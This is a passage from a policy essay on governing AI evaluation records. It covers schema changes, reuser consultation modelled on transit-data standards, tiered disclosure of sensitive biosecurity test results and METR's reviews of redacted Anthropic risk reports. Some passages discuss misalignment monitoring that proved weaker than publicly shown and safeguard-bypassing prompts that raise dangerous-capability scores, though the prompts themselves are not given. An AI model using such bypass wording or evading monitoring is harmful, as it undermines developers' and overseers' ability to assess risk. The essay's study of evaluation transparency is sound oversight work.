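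AI researchers make similar repairs. Batzner and colleagues note that a large analysis of published results can take weeks of data cleaning before any research starts. They estimate that rerunning all the tests in their database would cost about $221,000, using a mid-priced model to answer the questions and another to mark the answers. This estimate is rough because it assumes 1,000 questions per benchmark, but it gives some idea of what usable records are worth collectively to the people who reuse them.

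People who reuse results face other obstacles besides cost. Much of the discussion takes place on GitHub and Slack, in terms that a hospital's purchasing officer wouldn't recognise. Many people also don't know they will reuse results until they need one. A journalist who starts checking a company's safety claim in March is too late to comment on a draft if comments closed in January.

### Comments and issue trackers

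A public comment period is the easiest way to consult the people who reuse results, but also the weakest, because the host can read every comment and change nothing. An open issue tracker is somewhat better, since everyone can see the question, the reply and how long the reply took.

EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* lists a feedback form, a public roadmap and two issue trackers for Evaluation Cards, and every record links to a way of correcting it. Only one of the four actions the page suggests for policymakers is to tell the project what evidence they need. The other three are to consult the site, cite it and spread the word.

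Under the project's rules, which Reuel and colleagues set out, anyone can propose a new field in writing, and the proposal then stays open for comment for 21 days. It passes unless a member of the steering group blocks it. That group consists of maintainers and at most two outside advisers, so a regulator or journalist can object to a proposal but can block it only as one of those advisers. The maintainers promise to sort new issues within 30 days if someone has tagged them "governance" or "security", but they set no deadline for other issues, such as a reuser's report of a confusing field.

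Batzner and colleagues consulted roughly 150 researchers about Every Eval Ever, including benchmark creators, leaderboard operators, developers of testing software, governance experts and people from industry. That is a wide consultation for a young project, but most of these groups produce or publish results, and the list doesn't mention regulators, buyers or journalists.

### A reuser's comment on averages

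In the EvalEval Coalition's July 2026 review of the Every Eval Ever schema, a reuser whose software reads the records automatically pointed out that some entries are averages over a whole suite of benchmarks, such as "Mean win rate" in the results from Stanford's HELM. The schema doesn't distinguish these from entries for a single benchmark, so the software has no reliable way to tell them apart.

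A HELM record for GPT-4o shows why people who reuse results should have a say. It has six entries: five benchmarks and a "Mean score" of 0.634, which is the average of the five. A researcher who averages all six entries still gets 0.634, so the mistake is easy to miss until they add a result from elsewhere. Suppose the model scored 0.90 on one other benchmark. The correct average over the six benchmarks is 0.678. If the software also counts the mean as a benchmark, the average falls to 0.672, because HELM now supplies six of the seven scores instead of five of six. That difference is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models, and the benchmark count is also wrong.

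The reuser proposed a field called `is_aggregate`, which would be true for suite averages and false for everything else, but thought recording the level of each score would be even better. Someone objected that every score in the file is already an aggregate, since even a single benchmark's score averages over many questions. Taken literally, the objection is right, but it only concerns the name, and calling the field `is_suite_average` would avoid it.

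A third participant thought the real solution was nesting, in which each score would sit under the benchmark or suite it belongs to. The participant cited Global MMLU Lite, a benchmark with a score for each language and another for all languages together. Nesting can handle any number of levels, unlike a yes-or-no field, which handles only one. But it would take more work, because old records lack this structure and someone would have to rewrite the converters. The maintainers could add an optional field now as a routine change and introduce nesting in a later version, but for a while the format would have two ways to record the same fact.

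The review records no decision. Evaluation Cards has solved the problem for its own site, where the software marks HELM's "Mean score" as a summary and leaves it out of overall averages. Anyone who reads the original database still has to write similar rules, and such rules make mistakes. When Reuel and colleagues checked how well their software recognised the names in the database, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If the person filing the record stated once that a score is a summary, no reuser would have to work it out.

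### Interviews, reserved seats and pay

Interviews reach people who would never use an issue tracker. Reuel and colleagues first reviewed the literature, narrowing 748 papers to 52 and extracting 730 recommendations. They then interviewed practitioners between February and April 2026, reporting ten interviewees in the abstract but twelve in the methods section. Their interview guide includes a good question that a civil servant can answer without having seen a schema: "When you look at evaluation results, what are you trying to decide?"

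All the policy interviewees wanted to know who had reported a score, and all of them wanted clear takeaways, which led the team to add the summary view. But the team had drafted its framework from the literature before the interviews, which mainly affected how the site presents information. The team listed twelve participants, including four in government and six in industry, and described none as a journalist or a buyer of AI products. Seven were in North America. The team recruited through its own contacts and acknowledges that it may have missed critical views.

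Reserved seats give reusers a vote as well as a chance to be heard. Reusers need more than one seat, because a hospital buyer can't speak for journalists, and if a lone member misses a meeting, reusers have no one to represent them. Reuser groups should also choose their own representatives, because the host would be tempted to pick people who cause no trouble.

Paying reusers would directly offset the cost of taking part. The European Union already helps to fund ANEC, an association that represents consumers on European standards committees. For an evaluation format, paying three reusers $100 an hour for 60 hours each would cost $18,000 a year, about a twelfth of what it would cost to rerun the tests in the Every Eval Ever database. The money shouldn't come from a company whose models the format covers, for the same reasons that apply to evaluators.

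Every Eval Ever rewards substantial contributions with co-authorship of the paper that accompanies a release. This works well for academics, who need publications, and requires no funding. It is of little use to a purchasing officer, which may be one reason so many of the people involved are researchers.

### How public transport data gives users a vote

The strongest protection for reusers is a rule that nobody can add a field until someone has used it. The General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS) has such a rule. Transit agencies ("producers") use GTFS to publish routes, stops and timetables, and apps such as Google Maps ("consumers") use the data to plan journeys.

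Bibiana McHugh, who worked for TriMet, the transit agency in Portland, Oregon, gives a first-hand account of how the General Transit Feed Specification began in *Pioneering Open Data Standards*, a chapter of Beyond Transparency. In 2005 she wanted transit directions to be as easy to find as driving directions. TriMet gave its timetable data to a small Google team that was building a journey planner, and the first version went live that December. Google and several agencies then turned TriMet's files into a common format, originally called the Google Transit Feed Specification. Other agencies had worried that only Google would benefit, and app developers hesitated to build on a format with Google in its name. McHugh says that changing "Google" to "General" greatly reduced their resistance.

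Consulting too few people also caused problems for the early format. Open Data Institute's *GTFS & GTFS-RT* (2018) reports that Google and TriMet developed it under non-disclosure agreements, and that people requested changes as soon as it launched. The format didn't include fares, for instance. In 2018 anyone could propose a change, but Google still had ultimate control of the format.

MobilityData, a Canadian non-profit that began as an RMI project in 2015 and became independent in 2019, has since taken over as maintainer. In *The appearance of MobilityData and the effect on the GTFS ecosystem*, a member of the GTFS mailing list complained that an organisation with industry sponsors was placing itself above the community. The current rules partly address this complaint, since GTFS's *Roles and Responsibilities* bars the maintainer from voting. The official text is still in a repository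 under Google's name.

The community has changed its voting rules once, in July 2025. MobilityData also maintains GBFS, a similar format for shared bikes and scooters, whose changes are tested at a different point in the process. The table compares the rules for changing what the data can contain.

| | GTFS before July 2025 | GTFS now | GBFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to use the change | One producer and one consumer "should" | At least one of each, in public, for a week or more | At least one of each |
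| When | Before the vote | Between two votes | After the vote, before the change becomes official |
| Votes needed | Three, all in favour | Five, including two producers and two consumers | Three, none against, including one producer and one consumer |
| Share in favour | 100% | 100% to start testing, 80% to adopt | 100% |

Under GTFS's *Change Process*, a test must use a real timetable feed and a real app that the public can use. Voters name their organisation and link to the feed or app they represent, so a company can't fill the consumers' quota with people who don't represent a consumer. An organisation that is both a producer and a consumer must choose one role. A vote against a change counts only if the voter explains what would fix the problem. With the minimum periods for discussion, review, voting and testing, a change takes at least seven weeks.

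GTFS tests a change before adopting it, which keeps bad ideas out of the standard, but testers may build something that the community then rejects. GBFS approves a change before testing it, so testers know it has already passed, but it can remain a "release candidate" indefinitely if nobody implements it.

Turnout is low even with these rules, although thousands of agencies use the format. Cripotos (2025), in *PR #544 [Governance] New GTFS Schedule Governance Proposal*, announced that the new rules had passed by seven votes to none after two years of community feedback. The voters were Google, the Transit app, two firms that work with transit data, and three public transport bodies, but no passenger groups. On the GTFS Changes mailing list, one proposal passed in February 2026 with six votes, and another passed its vote to test in March with five, the minimum. A quota guarantees that a few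 reusers take part, but it doesn't make them representative.

### Adapting the rule to AI evaluations

An AI format could copy the main idea. Before a field becomes compulsory, at least one evaluator would have to fill it in for real results, and at least one unrelated reuser would have to rely on it for something public, such as a news article, a purchasing decision or a research paper. Every Eval Ever already has half of this rule, because it only adds a field for a fact that somebody has reported. Most contributors must also consider the field necessary, but no reuser has to show what it is good for.

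The GTFS rules require the first vote to be unanimous, which would be dangerous here because a single developer could block a field on safeguards before anyone had tried it. Unanimity suits transit better, because agencies and app makers both gain when passengers can find a bus. The 80% rule is less dangerous, but two opponents can still defeat a change whenever fewer than ten people vote. A safer rule would require a two-thirds majority, with at least two reusers taking part who don't work for a tested company.

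Requiring a producer to try a proposed field could also give developers a veto. If only developers know a fact, such as which internal version they tested, they can all decline to try the field and then point out that nobody has used it. In that case, a reuser should be able to demonstrate the field with invented data, and the committee could make the field compulsory from a fixed date.

### Whose interests come first

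GTFS and the internet's standards community have opposite priorities when producers and users want different things. GTFS's *Former Governance* includes the principle that feeds should be easy to create and read, but that ease of creation takes precedence because there will be more publishers than readers. That made sense for small bus agencies. McHugh's team chose plain spreadsheet files, which critics called old-fashioned, so that any agency could edit them.

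RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), argues instead that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. Mark Nottingham wrote it for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF. He defines end users as the people whose activities the standards support, and warns against assuming that government participants represent them. By that definition, even the people who reuse AI evaluation results are often intermediaries. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model reads the evaluation record on behalf of patients, who live with the consequences.

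The two principles suit different filers. A student who tests an open model in an evening is like a small bus agency, and would not file a record if the form were long and compulsory. A developer with hundreds of staff can reasonably be asked to fill in more fields, especially when its results bear on public safety. A format could make fields such as active safeguards compulsory for developers that test their own models and optional for everyone else.

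### Measuring whether consultation changes anything

A host can consult hundreds of people and still publish the text it would have written anyway. To let outsiders check whether consultation made a difference, it should publish a log of each problem raised, the kind of person who raised it, the date of the first reply, and the decision with its date and reason. Anyone can then calculate how many problems the host ruled on, how many led to a change and how long each took.

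The figures should be separate for reusers and producers. If 70% of developers' requests led to a change and only 20% of reusers' requests did, the host would need to explain the gap. The gap may be justified, since reusers sometimes ask for facts that nobody has.

The July 2026 review had 79 open comments and none resolved, but that total is a poor measure of neglect. It includes replies such as "Agreed" and "Good idea", and three of the comments are about the same question, suite averages. It also leaves out work under way, such as a proposed software fix for inconsistent entries in the field on the evaluator's relationship to the developer. The delay is better evidence. One comment already had a reaction dated 25 May, so it had been open for more than seven weeks when the coalition compiled the summary in mid-July.

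A host could improve its score by closing every difficult request as "declined", so an outsider should read a sample of the refusals each year and publish an opinion on whether the reasons are sound. It's also worth following up with the people who complained. For the suite averages, the maintainers could ask the reuser whether the software still has to guess.

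## Recording results that cannot be published in full

Some of the facts that reusers ask for would be dangerous to publish. The answer key for a test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus explains how to grow the virus. If a report quotes the wording that got a model to ignore its safeguards, any reader can use it. Developers also withhold facts for commercial reasons, since a detailed report could reveal their training methods to rivals.

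Publishing a report can do harm even if it contains no instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief on how its member companies think about these tests, warns of "attention hazards" as well as information hazards. A report creates an attention hazard if it alerts attackers to a danger they hadn't thought of. Almost any detail of a biological test could do this.

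Because the category is so broad, control of the format matters more for secret results than for ordinary ones. Outsiders can often rerun a test on a public benchmark even if the developer omits a setting, but they cannot rerun a secret test, so whoever defines "sensitive" decides what the public learns. A company with a bad result has a motive to define it broadly. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years. If a format let developers withhold data by labelling it "sensitive" without explanation, a company in that position would have a respectable-sounding reason to leave the data out.

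### Sorting facts into tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's brief sorts the facts about a biological test into three tiers and allows wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm.

| Tier | Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the general method, an example question without hazardous details, the main findings and the limitations |
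| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full accounts of how an attacker might use the model, detailed methods and analysis, elicitation techniques |
| Private | The developer and evaluator, and sometimes security agencies | Specific weak points of the model, its training data, private test sets |

For eight of the 18 kinds of fact in the brief, the tier can change with the result. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the public can't yet use the model and the test found a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. The brief also says some experts argue that a developer should disclose more than usual when it claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. That is sensible, because a report on a harmless model contains less that could help an attacker.

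Withholding only some results can reveal information about them. Suppose a developer publishes its elicitation methods for four models and withholds them for the fifth. Readers, including attackers, will guess that the fifth model did something alarming. The developer could avoid this by withholding the methods for all five, but then readers would lose four harmless reports. A format can limit the problem by making a few facts public whatever the result, such as the overall level of risk and the existence of each withheld item. For everything else, the developer should choose the disclosure tier before running the test wherever it can.

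The tiers also conflict with STREAM over elicitation. STREAM asks developers to describe their elicitation techniques in the public report, while the Forum's brief puts them in the trusted networks tier. Many experts the Forum heard from wanted the techniques made public, but there was no consensus. As a compromise, the brief suggests publishing a general measure such as the hours spent. A developer that followed the brief could therefore publish a low score but withhold from the public the details that would show whether the test was weak.

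The middle tier depends on a network that someone has to run. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that people have tried sharing evidence privately between AI companies and found it very difficult. Cotra works at METR and has an evaluator's interest in openness, but the difficulty is a practical one and may leave the tier empty. The brief's list of trusted recipients doesn't mention legislators, journalists or buyers.

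### Asking someone else to vouch for the missing facts

STREAM relies on an attestation from an independent body, such as a government AI institute, instead of tiers. McCaslin and colleagues flag the criteria most likely to need one, but they let a developer use an attestation for any other fact if it reasonably believes that disclosure would be against the public interest.

Under this rule, the developer still decides what is sensitive, but it has to show the fact to someone who may disagree, which makes the "sensitive" label harder to use casually. The test is the public interest, so an ordinary trade secret wouldn't obviously qualify.

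The two designs work well together because tiers determine who may see a fact, and an attestation lets everyone else know that a competent outsider has seen it.

### Five fields for a withheld item

A record could combine the two designs with five fields for each withheld item:

- Kind of fact: a plain description that gives nothing away. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who worked on the report, listed the redactions in a public comment. They were details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Three lines were enough.
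- Reason: one or more entries from a fixed list, such as danger to the public, a weak point in the model, protection of the test for later use, or a trade secret. Danger and trade secrets need separate entries because they justify different things. A trade secret is a reason to keep a fact from rivals, but not from a regulator.
- Who decided: the person's role and employer, and whether they decided before or after seeing the result.
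- Who has seen it: every outside body with access, and its answers to two questions. Does the withheld fact affect the conclusion, and is the public summary a fair account of it?
- Review: a date, an event, or whichever comes first. The Forum's brief suggests sharing details of a weak point more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

The format's committee should maintain the list of reasons for withholding results. The developer should choose from that list, and the attesting body should be able to dispute the choice in the record. If developers could write their own reasons, they would soon default to vague ones such as "sensitive". Until a schema adopts these fields, evaluators could put them in an extension field, provided they all use the same names.

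### One record from test to release

Suppose Aldgate, an invented developer, tests a new model on 200 private questions about fixing failed virus experiments. Virologists who took the same test averaged 55%. Before testing the model, Aldgate's head of biosecurity decides to withhold the questions and publish only one example, with the virus's name removed.

The model answers 82 questions correctly, or 41%. Aldgate's staff then find instructions that raise the score to 116, or 58%. The instructions would help an attacker as much as they helped the testers, so Aldgate withholds them and the higher score. In its draft record, Aldgate reports the 41% and concludes that the model is below expert level.

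Aldgate sends everything to a government institute, which reruns 50 of the questions with the instructions. The model answers 30 correctly. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way. A score of 41% supports Aldgate's conclusion, but 58% does not. The institute answers that the withheld material affects the conclusion and that the summary is unfair. Aldgate publishes both scores, drops the claim, and withholds only the wording of the instructions.

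| Field | Test questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of fact | 199 questions and all the answers | Wording that raised the score from 41% to 58% |
| Reason | Danger to the public | Weak point in the model |
| Who decided | Aldgate's head of biosecurity, before the test | The same person, after the test |
| Who has seen it | The institute, which read all 200. Summary fair | The institute, which reran 50 questions. Summary fair after correction |
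| Review | 1 March 2028 | When Aldgate fixes the weakness, or on 1 March 2028 at the latest |

In September 2027 Aldgate changes the model's safeguards, and the institute confirms that the instructions no longer work. Aldgate publishes the instructions, and the maintainers add a dated entry without deleting the old one. Researchers can now judge whether the testers tried hard enough. In March 2028 the questions are still dangerous, so Aldgate and the institute renew the entry for a year and give their reason.

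If Aldgate had let the review date pass, the database should have marked the entry as overdue, because software shouldn't publish dangerous questions when somebody forgets a deadline. Automatic release would be a better default for trade secrets, which lose value with time. A validator could check that all five fields were complete and that the review date was in the future, but only the institute could have caught the misleading conclusion.

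### METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic

METR has already worked under similar conditions. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and it has given METR fuller, private versions to review.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined the part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer never intended. The reviewers worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk to be low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public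 evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report could not have known this and would have been too confident in the monitoring.

In November METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

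METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is close to the first of the five fields. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions matter because the public evidence is imprecise. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR's main benchmark analysis gave a speedup of 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Readers can't tell how far the redacted evidence narrows that range, and METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

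A single yes-or-no field for redactions would make the October review look more open than the November one, even though METR saw far more in November. A record therefore needs to include both what the reviewer had access to and what the company removed.

The November work also shows why an attesting body should judge the public summary. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the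 true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty that a regulator would most want to know about.

Some omissions involve no redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, found no specific redactions to comment on, yet the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published. METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. During the autumn investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. The "kind of fact" field should therefore cover evidence that never appeared in the report, and a record should list any check the parties planned and then abandoned.

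A dispute over who may see the November evidence is still open. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. On the same day Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish information does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

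Byrne is right about the principle. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could set conditions, such as having members of parliament read the report in a secure room. Its stated reason also combines two claims, that disclosure would cost it money and that faster rivals would be bad for everyone. If the two claims had separate entries, Anthropic would have to explain how a confidential reading would cause either harm.

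### Conclusions without evidence

Some researchers want outside auditors to have this kind of access routinely. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. Level 1 is an audit over a limited period, and Level 4 is continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's own statements.

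A reporting format could use the levels to publish a conclusion without its evidence. A record could state that an auditor found, at Level 2, that the safeguards worked as the developer described. The level would describe how thorough the audit was, so a high level wouldn't indicate that the model was safe. But the level alone would leave out important details about the auditor's access. METR's autumn investigation had unusually deep access to internal data, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. A record should list these facts beside the level. Auditors also shouldn't grade their own audits, since generous grades would help them win more work.

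The main objection to attestations and assurance levels is that they require the public to trust people it can't check. Cotra argues that when evaluators publish their evidence, readers have to trust that they aren't lying but can form their own view of what the evidence means. Without it, readers must also trust the evaluators' judgement on questions that have no settled methods. METR conceded that its November report made readers rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

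In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR caught this mistake because it could compare the summary with the underlying answers. If METR made a similar mistake with the redacted evidence in November, no outsider could catch it.

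People usually defend redacted reports by saying that the alternative is no report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for the investigation, and suggested that Congress should demand the full version. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This is a good argument for publishing one report on a company's terms, but a weaker one for building those terms into a format, because every company would then expect them.

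The competitive argument for withholding details also has limits, because rivals can learn safety methods from a detailed report as well as ways to go faster. Cotra points out that AI companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, since sharing them privately is legally and socially awkward. A format could accept "trade secret" as a reason to withhold training methods but not to withhold how well a company's monitoring works.

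METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This is a compact way to show readers how much they are taking on trust, though METR itself judges what is important. A format could require such a statement and store it as a field, so that researchers could separate the conclusions that rest on public evidence from those that don't. Where a claim that a model is safe depends on withheld evidence, a second body, chosen by the format's host rather than the company, should see that evidence too.

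## Changing the format without spoiling old results

If a schema adopted the five fields for withheld items, new records would have them but old ones would not. A researcher who counted withheld items per year would then see an apparent jump in secrecy in the year of the change, even if developers' behavior had stayed the same. AI tests change too quickly for the format to stay fixed, but maintainers can help readers distinguish a change in the format or the test from a change in the models.

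### What has a version

Five things behind a published score can change separately, and each change can look like news about a model.

| What changes | Example | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Record schema | Scores move from fractions to percentages | The model got a hundred times better |
| Benchmark | Its maintainers remove some broken questions | A newer model is more capable |
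| Testing software | An update gives the model more time | A newer model is more capable |
| Model | The company updates it without changing its name | Two evaluators disagree about one model |
| Record | Someone corrects a typing error and files the result again | Two separate tests agree |

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives a worked example of a false trend. Inspect Evals is a library of more than 200 tests for the Inspect program. A researcher runs GPT-4o on MLE-Bench, which tests how well AI agents do in machine-learning competitions, and gets 90.9%. The researcher then updates the library, runs GPT-5 and gets 95.5%. Between the two runs, however, the library's maintainers had raised the time limit to six minutes, and a model may do better with more time.

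To find out how much of the 4.6-point gain came from the model, the researcher can compare both models on either version. GPT-4o scores 92.0% on the new version, 3.5 points behind GPT-5, and GPT-5 scores 94.0% on the old version, 3.1 points ahead of GPT-4o. These scores are invented, and all the gaps are within the margin of error. The change to MLE-Bench's time limit is real, though. It came on 26 February 2026, a week after another update dropped a competition that was no longer available, so anyone tracking scores that month had to account for both changes.

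A test can also change when the software it depends on changes. Batzner and colleagues found that their rerun of one of Stanford's HELM tests used different questions from the official run because the two runs used different versions of pandas, a common data-handling library. The test picks 1,000 pairs of product listings at random, with a fixed starting number so that everyone should get the same pairs. But the two versions of pandas ordered the rows differently, so the same starting number picked different pairs. All 1,000 question numbers matched between the two runs, but none of the questions did. Batzner and colleagues could see this only because their software compares the text of the questions as well as the numbers.

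Model names hide changes too. GPT-4o ranks first by number of runs in the Every Eval Ever database, with 4,443, but it is listed without a date, even though the project's guide gives "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" as an example name. The same ranking lists "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" as separate models, with 610 and 604 runs.

When an AI model marks the answers, its version matters as well. Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, plans to record a separate version for the tested model, the testing software, the dataset, the marking guide and the marking model, which is a good list for any format.

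### What a version number promises

Software developers have the same problem, and many of them use semantic versioning. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, originally written by Tom Preston-Werner, requires three numbers for each release, as in 2.4.1. Developers raise the first number for a change that can break other people's software. Otherwise, they raise the middle number for an addition and the last for a fix. They must not alter a released version, even to fix a mistake. While the first number is 0, they may change anything at any time.

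By that standard, the maintainers of Every Eval Ever's schema, at version 0.2.2, have not yet promised to keep it stable. But under SemVer's guidance, software in real use should probably already be at 1.0.0. The schema is close to that point, with more than 200,000 results in the database and outside projects building on it.

A change to a record schema is backward compatible if new software can still read old records, and forward compatible if old software can read new records. Whoever runs a database needs backward compatibility, while someone reusing the records with a program they haven't updated for a year needs forward compatibility.

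| Change to the schema | New software reading old records | Old software reading new records | Number to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in a description | Works | Works | Last |
| Add an optional field | Works | Works only if the software ignores unknown fields | Middle |
| Make an optional field compulsory | Rejects records that lack it | Works | First |
| Rename a field | Can't find the value | Can't find the value | First |
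| Change a scale | Misreads the value | Misreads the value | First |

A change of scale is the most dangerous kind of format change because it raises no error. If a schema moved from fractions to percentages, an old record of 0.83 would still pass validation, and a reader would take it for less than 1%. Every Eval Ever stores the range of possible scores beside each score, which helps only if the reader's software checks it.

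The EvalEval Coalition's July 2026 review of the schema includes several such proposals. Besides the compulsory field for how the model was run, reviewers suggested renaming `eval_library` as `eval_harness` and storing a date as a number instead of text. The new name may be a little clearer, though one reviewer doubted it made much difference. Someone would have to update the project's converters for three testing programs and at least 15 other sources, as well as every program that reads the records.

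Semantic versioning is about whether software still works, but a change that is harmless to software can still ruin a comparison between old and new results. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* applies semantic versioning to the library as a whole, and a repair to a test's scoring raises only the last part of the version number, even though it may change a model's score.

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each test its own version label, such as 3-A. The number goes up when scores may no longer be comparable, for instance after a change to the questions, the instructions or the scoring. The letter changes when people have to run the test differently, for instance because a setting has a new name. Scores from 3-A and 3-B are comparable, but scores from 3-A and 4-A may not be.

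A change to what a term means should go through whatever approval process the host has for breaking changes. Suppose schema maintainers redefined "third-party" to exclude evaluators whom the developer pays. Every program would still work and the word in the records would be the same, but the number of independent tests shown on a chart would drop overnight.

### Extension fields and the Drupal case

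Four Drupal AI projects were each building ways to run tests and had no common format for the results, so their contributors decided to use Every Eval Ever's schema. According to Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking*, they first planned to put their own data in a block called `x_drupal` at the top level of each record, but version 0.2.2 of the schema doesn't allow top-level fields it doesn't define. They moved the data into `additional_details`, the extension field that appears inside several of the schema's blocks, and a trial version worked.

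The ban on unknown fields inconvenienced Drupal, but it catches mistakes. For example, the test date goes in an optional field called `evaluation_timestamp`. If someone types `evaluation_time` instead, the validator rejects the record and the person fixes it. If the schema allowed unknown fields, the record would pass, and searches by date would miss it.

The *Schema Reference* for eval_toolkit, a small testing toolkit, allows unknown top-level fields so that old programs can ignore new optional ones. Every Eval Ever does not allow them, so if an optional top-level field is added, the old validator will reject any record that uses it.

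For a public database with many volunteers, the stricter rule is probably better, since typing errors are common and most people filing records don't read the schema closely. It works only if the validator checks each record against the schema version listed in that record, rather than the latest version.

Extension fields also have drawbacks. Nobody outside Drupal will find its data without knowing what Drupal named the field, and another project may use the same name for something else. The maintainers could ask each project to start its field names with a prefix, such as "drupal_", and could keep a public list of those names. If several unrelated projects start recording the same fact, it probably deserves a proper field. Software that reuses the data will then have to check both fields, because old records will still have the fact in the extension field.

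### Notice periods and conversion

Under SemVer's rules, developers should mark a feature as outdated in at least one release before they remove it. To rename `eval_library`, the maintainers could add `eval_harness` in version 1.4, have the converters fill in both fields, and drop the old one in version 2.0. Programs that use either name would work until then. SemVer sets no minimum period, so the two releases could be a day apart. A format's host should promise a period in months. Six months would give the volunteers who maintain the converters a reasonable chance to catch up.

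Software can rename a field in 200,000 old records in minutes, but it can't supply a fact that nobody wrote down. If the maintainers required every record to name the service that ran the model, a converter would have to write "unknown" in about 98% of the existing rows. Guessing would be worse, because later readers couldn't tell the guesses from the facts.

Conversion can also create duplicates. The recommended identifier for an Every Eval Ever record includes its creation time. A reviewer pointed out in July that if this time changes when a record moves to a new version of the schema, the same result will appear twice. The safest approach is to keep the original, store the converted copy beside it with the original creation time, and state which version of the converter produced the copy.

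### Corrections and retractions

In the Every Eval Ever project, nobody may edit a record after the maintainers accept it, because other people's analyses may depend on it. Batzner and colleagues propose three ways to deal with errors and updates:

- **Correction.** The contributor files a new record. The old one stays, with a `superseded_by` link to its replacement, and the new one has a `preceded_by` link back.
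- **Retraction.** If a result came from faulty data or someone filed it by mistake, the record gets a "retracted" mark and a short reason, and it stays in the database.
- **New schema version.** Old records remain valid under the version their contributors used. The project provides conversion tools where it can, but doesn't overwrite the originals.

Suppose someone files a score of 71% under the wrong model's name, and a researcher uses it in a paper. If the maintainers keep the original record and link it to a correction, a reader who checks the paper a year later can find both. If they change the name in the original record instead, the reader will find a record that doesn't match the paper and won't know why.

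Batzner and colleagues also describe a harder, hypothetical case. A contributor copies an AI agent's results from a public leaderboard, and the agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated version of the testing software. Another contributor wants to keep the entry as a record of what the leaderboard published. The maintainers would keep it, mark it as disputed with a link to the discussion, and invite the developers to file a new result from the current software. They wouldn't rule on which run was right. That is sensible, since both runs may be accurate accounts of different tests.

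The proposed rules leave open where to record a retraction or a link to a replacement. Version 0.2.2 has no top-level field for either, and contributors can't add one. They could use an extension field, but reusers' software might not look there and would then count a corrected result twice. Adding either one would also alter a file that was supposed never to change. A separate public list of corrections and retractions would solve both problems, and the standard download could leave out every result on the list.

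Batzner and colleagues also don't specify who may retract a record. A developer shouldn't be able to retract an outside evaluator's result because it dislikes the score, so only the person who filed the record or the maintainers should be able to retract it, and they should publish the reason. The rule against deletion should have one exception. If a record accidentally includes instructions for making a weapon, the maintainers should remove the contents and keep only the identifier, the date and the reason.

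### A checklist score that falls by itself

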